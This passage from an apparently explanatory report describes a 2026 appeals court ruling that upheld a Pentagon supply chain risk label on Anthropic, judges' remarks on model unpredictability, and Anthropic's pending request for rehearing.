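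On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the label, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had cited the model's unreliability as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons. At the hearing in May, two of the judges had treated the model's unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon distrust the supplier. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," said Judge Gregory Katsas, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

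Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would concern the defense secretary's powers over suppliers and would not establish how often a current model picks the wrong target.
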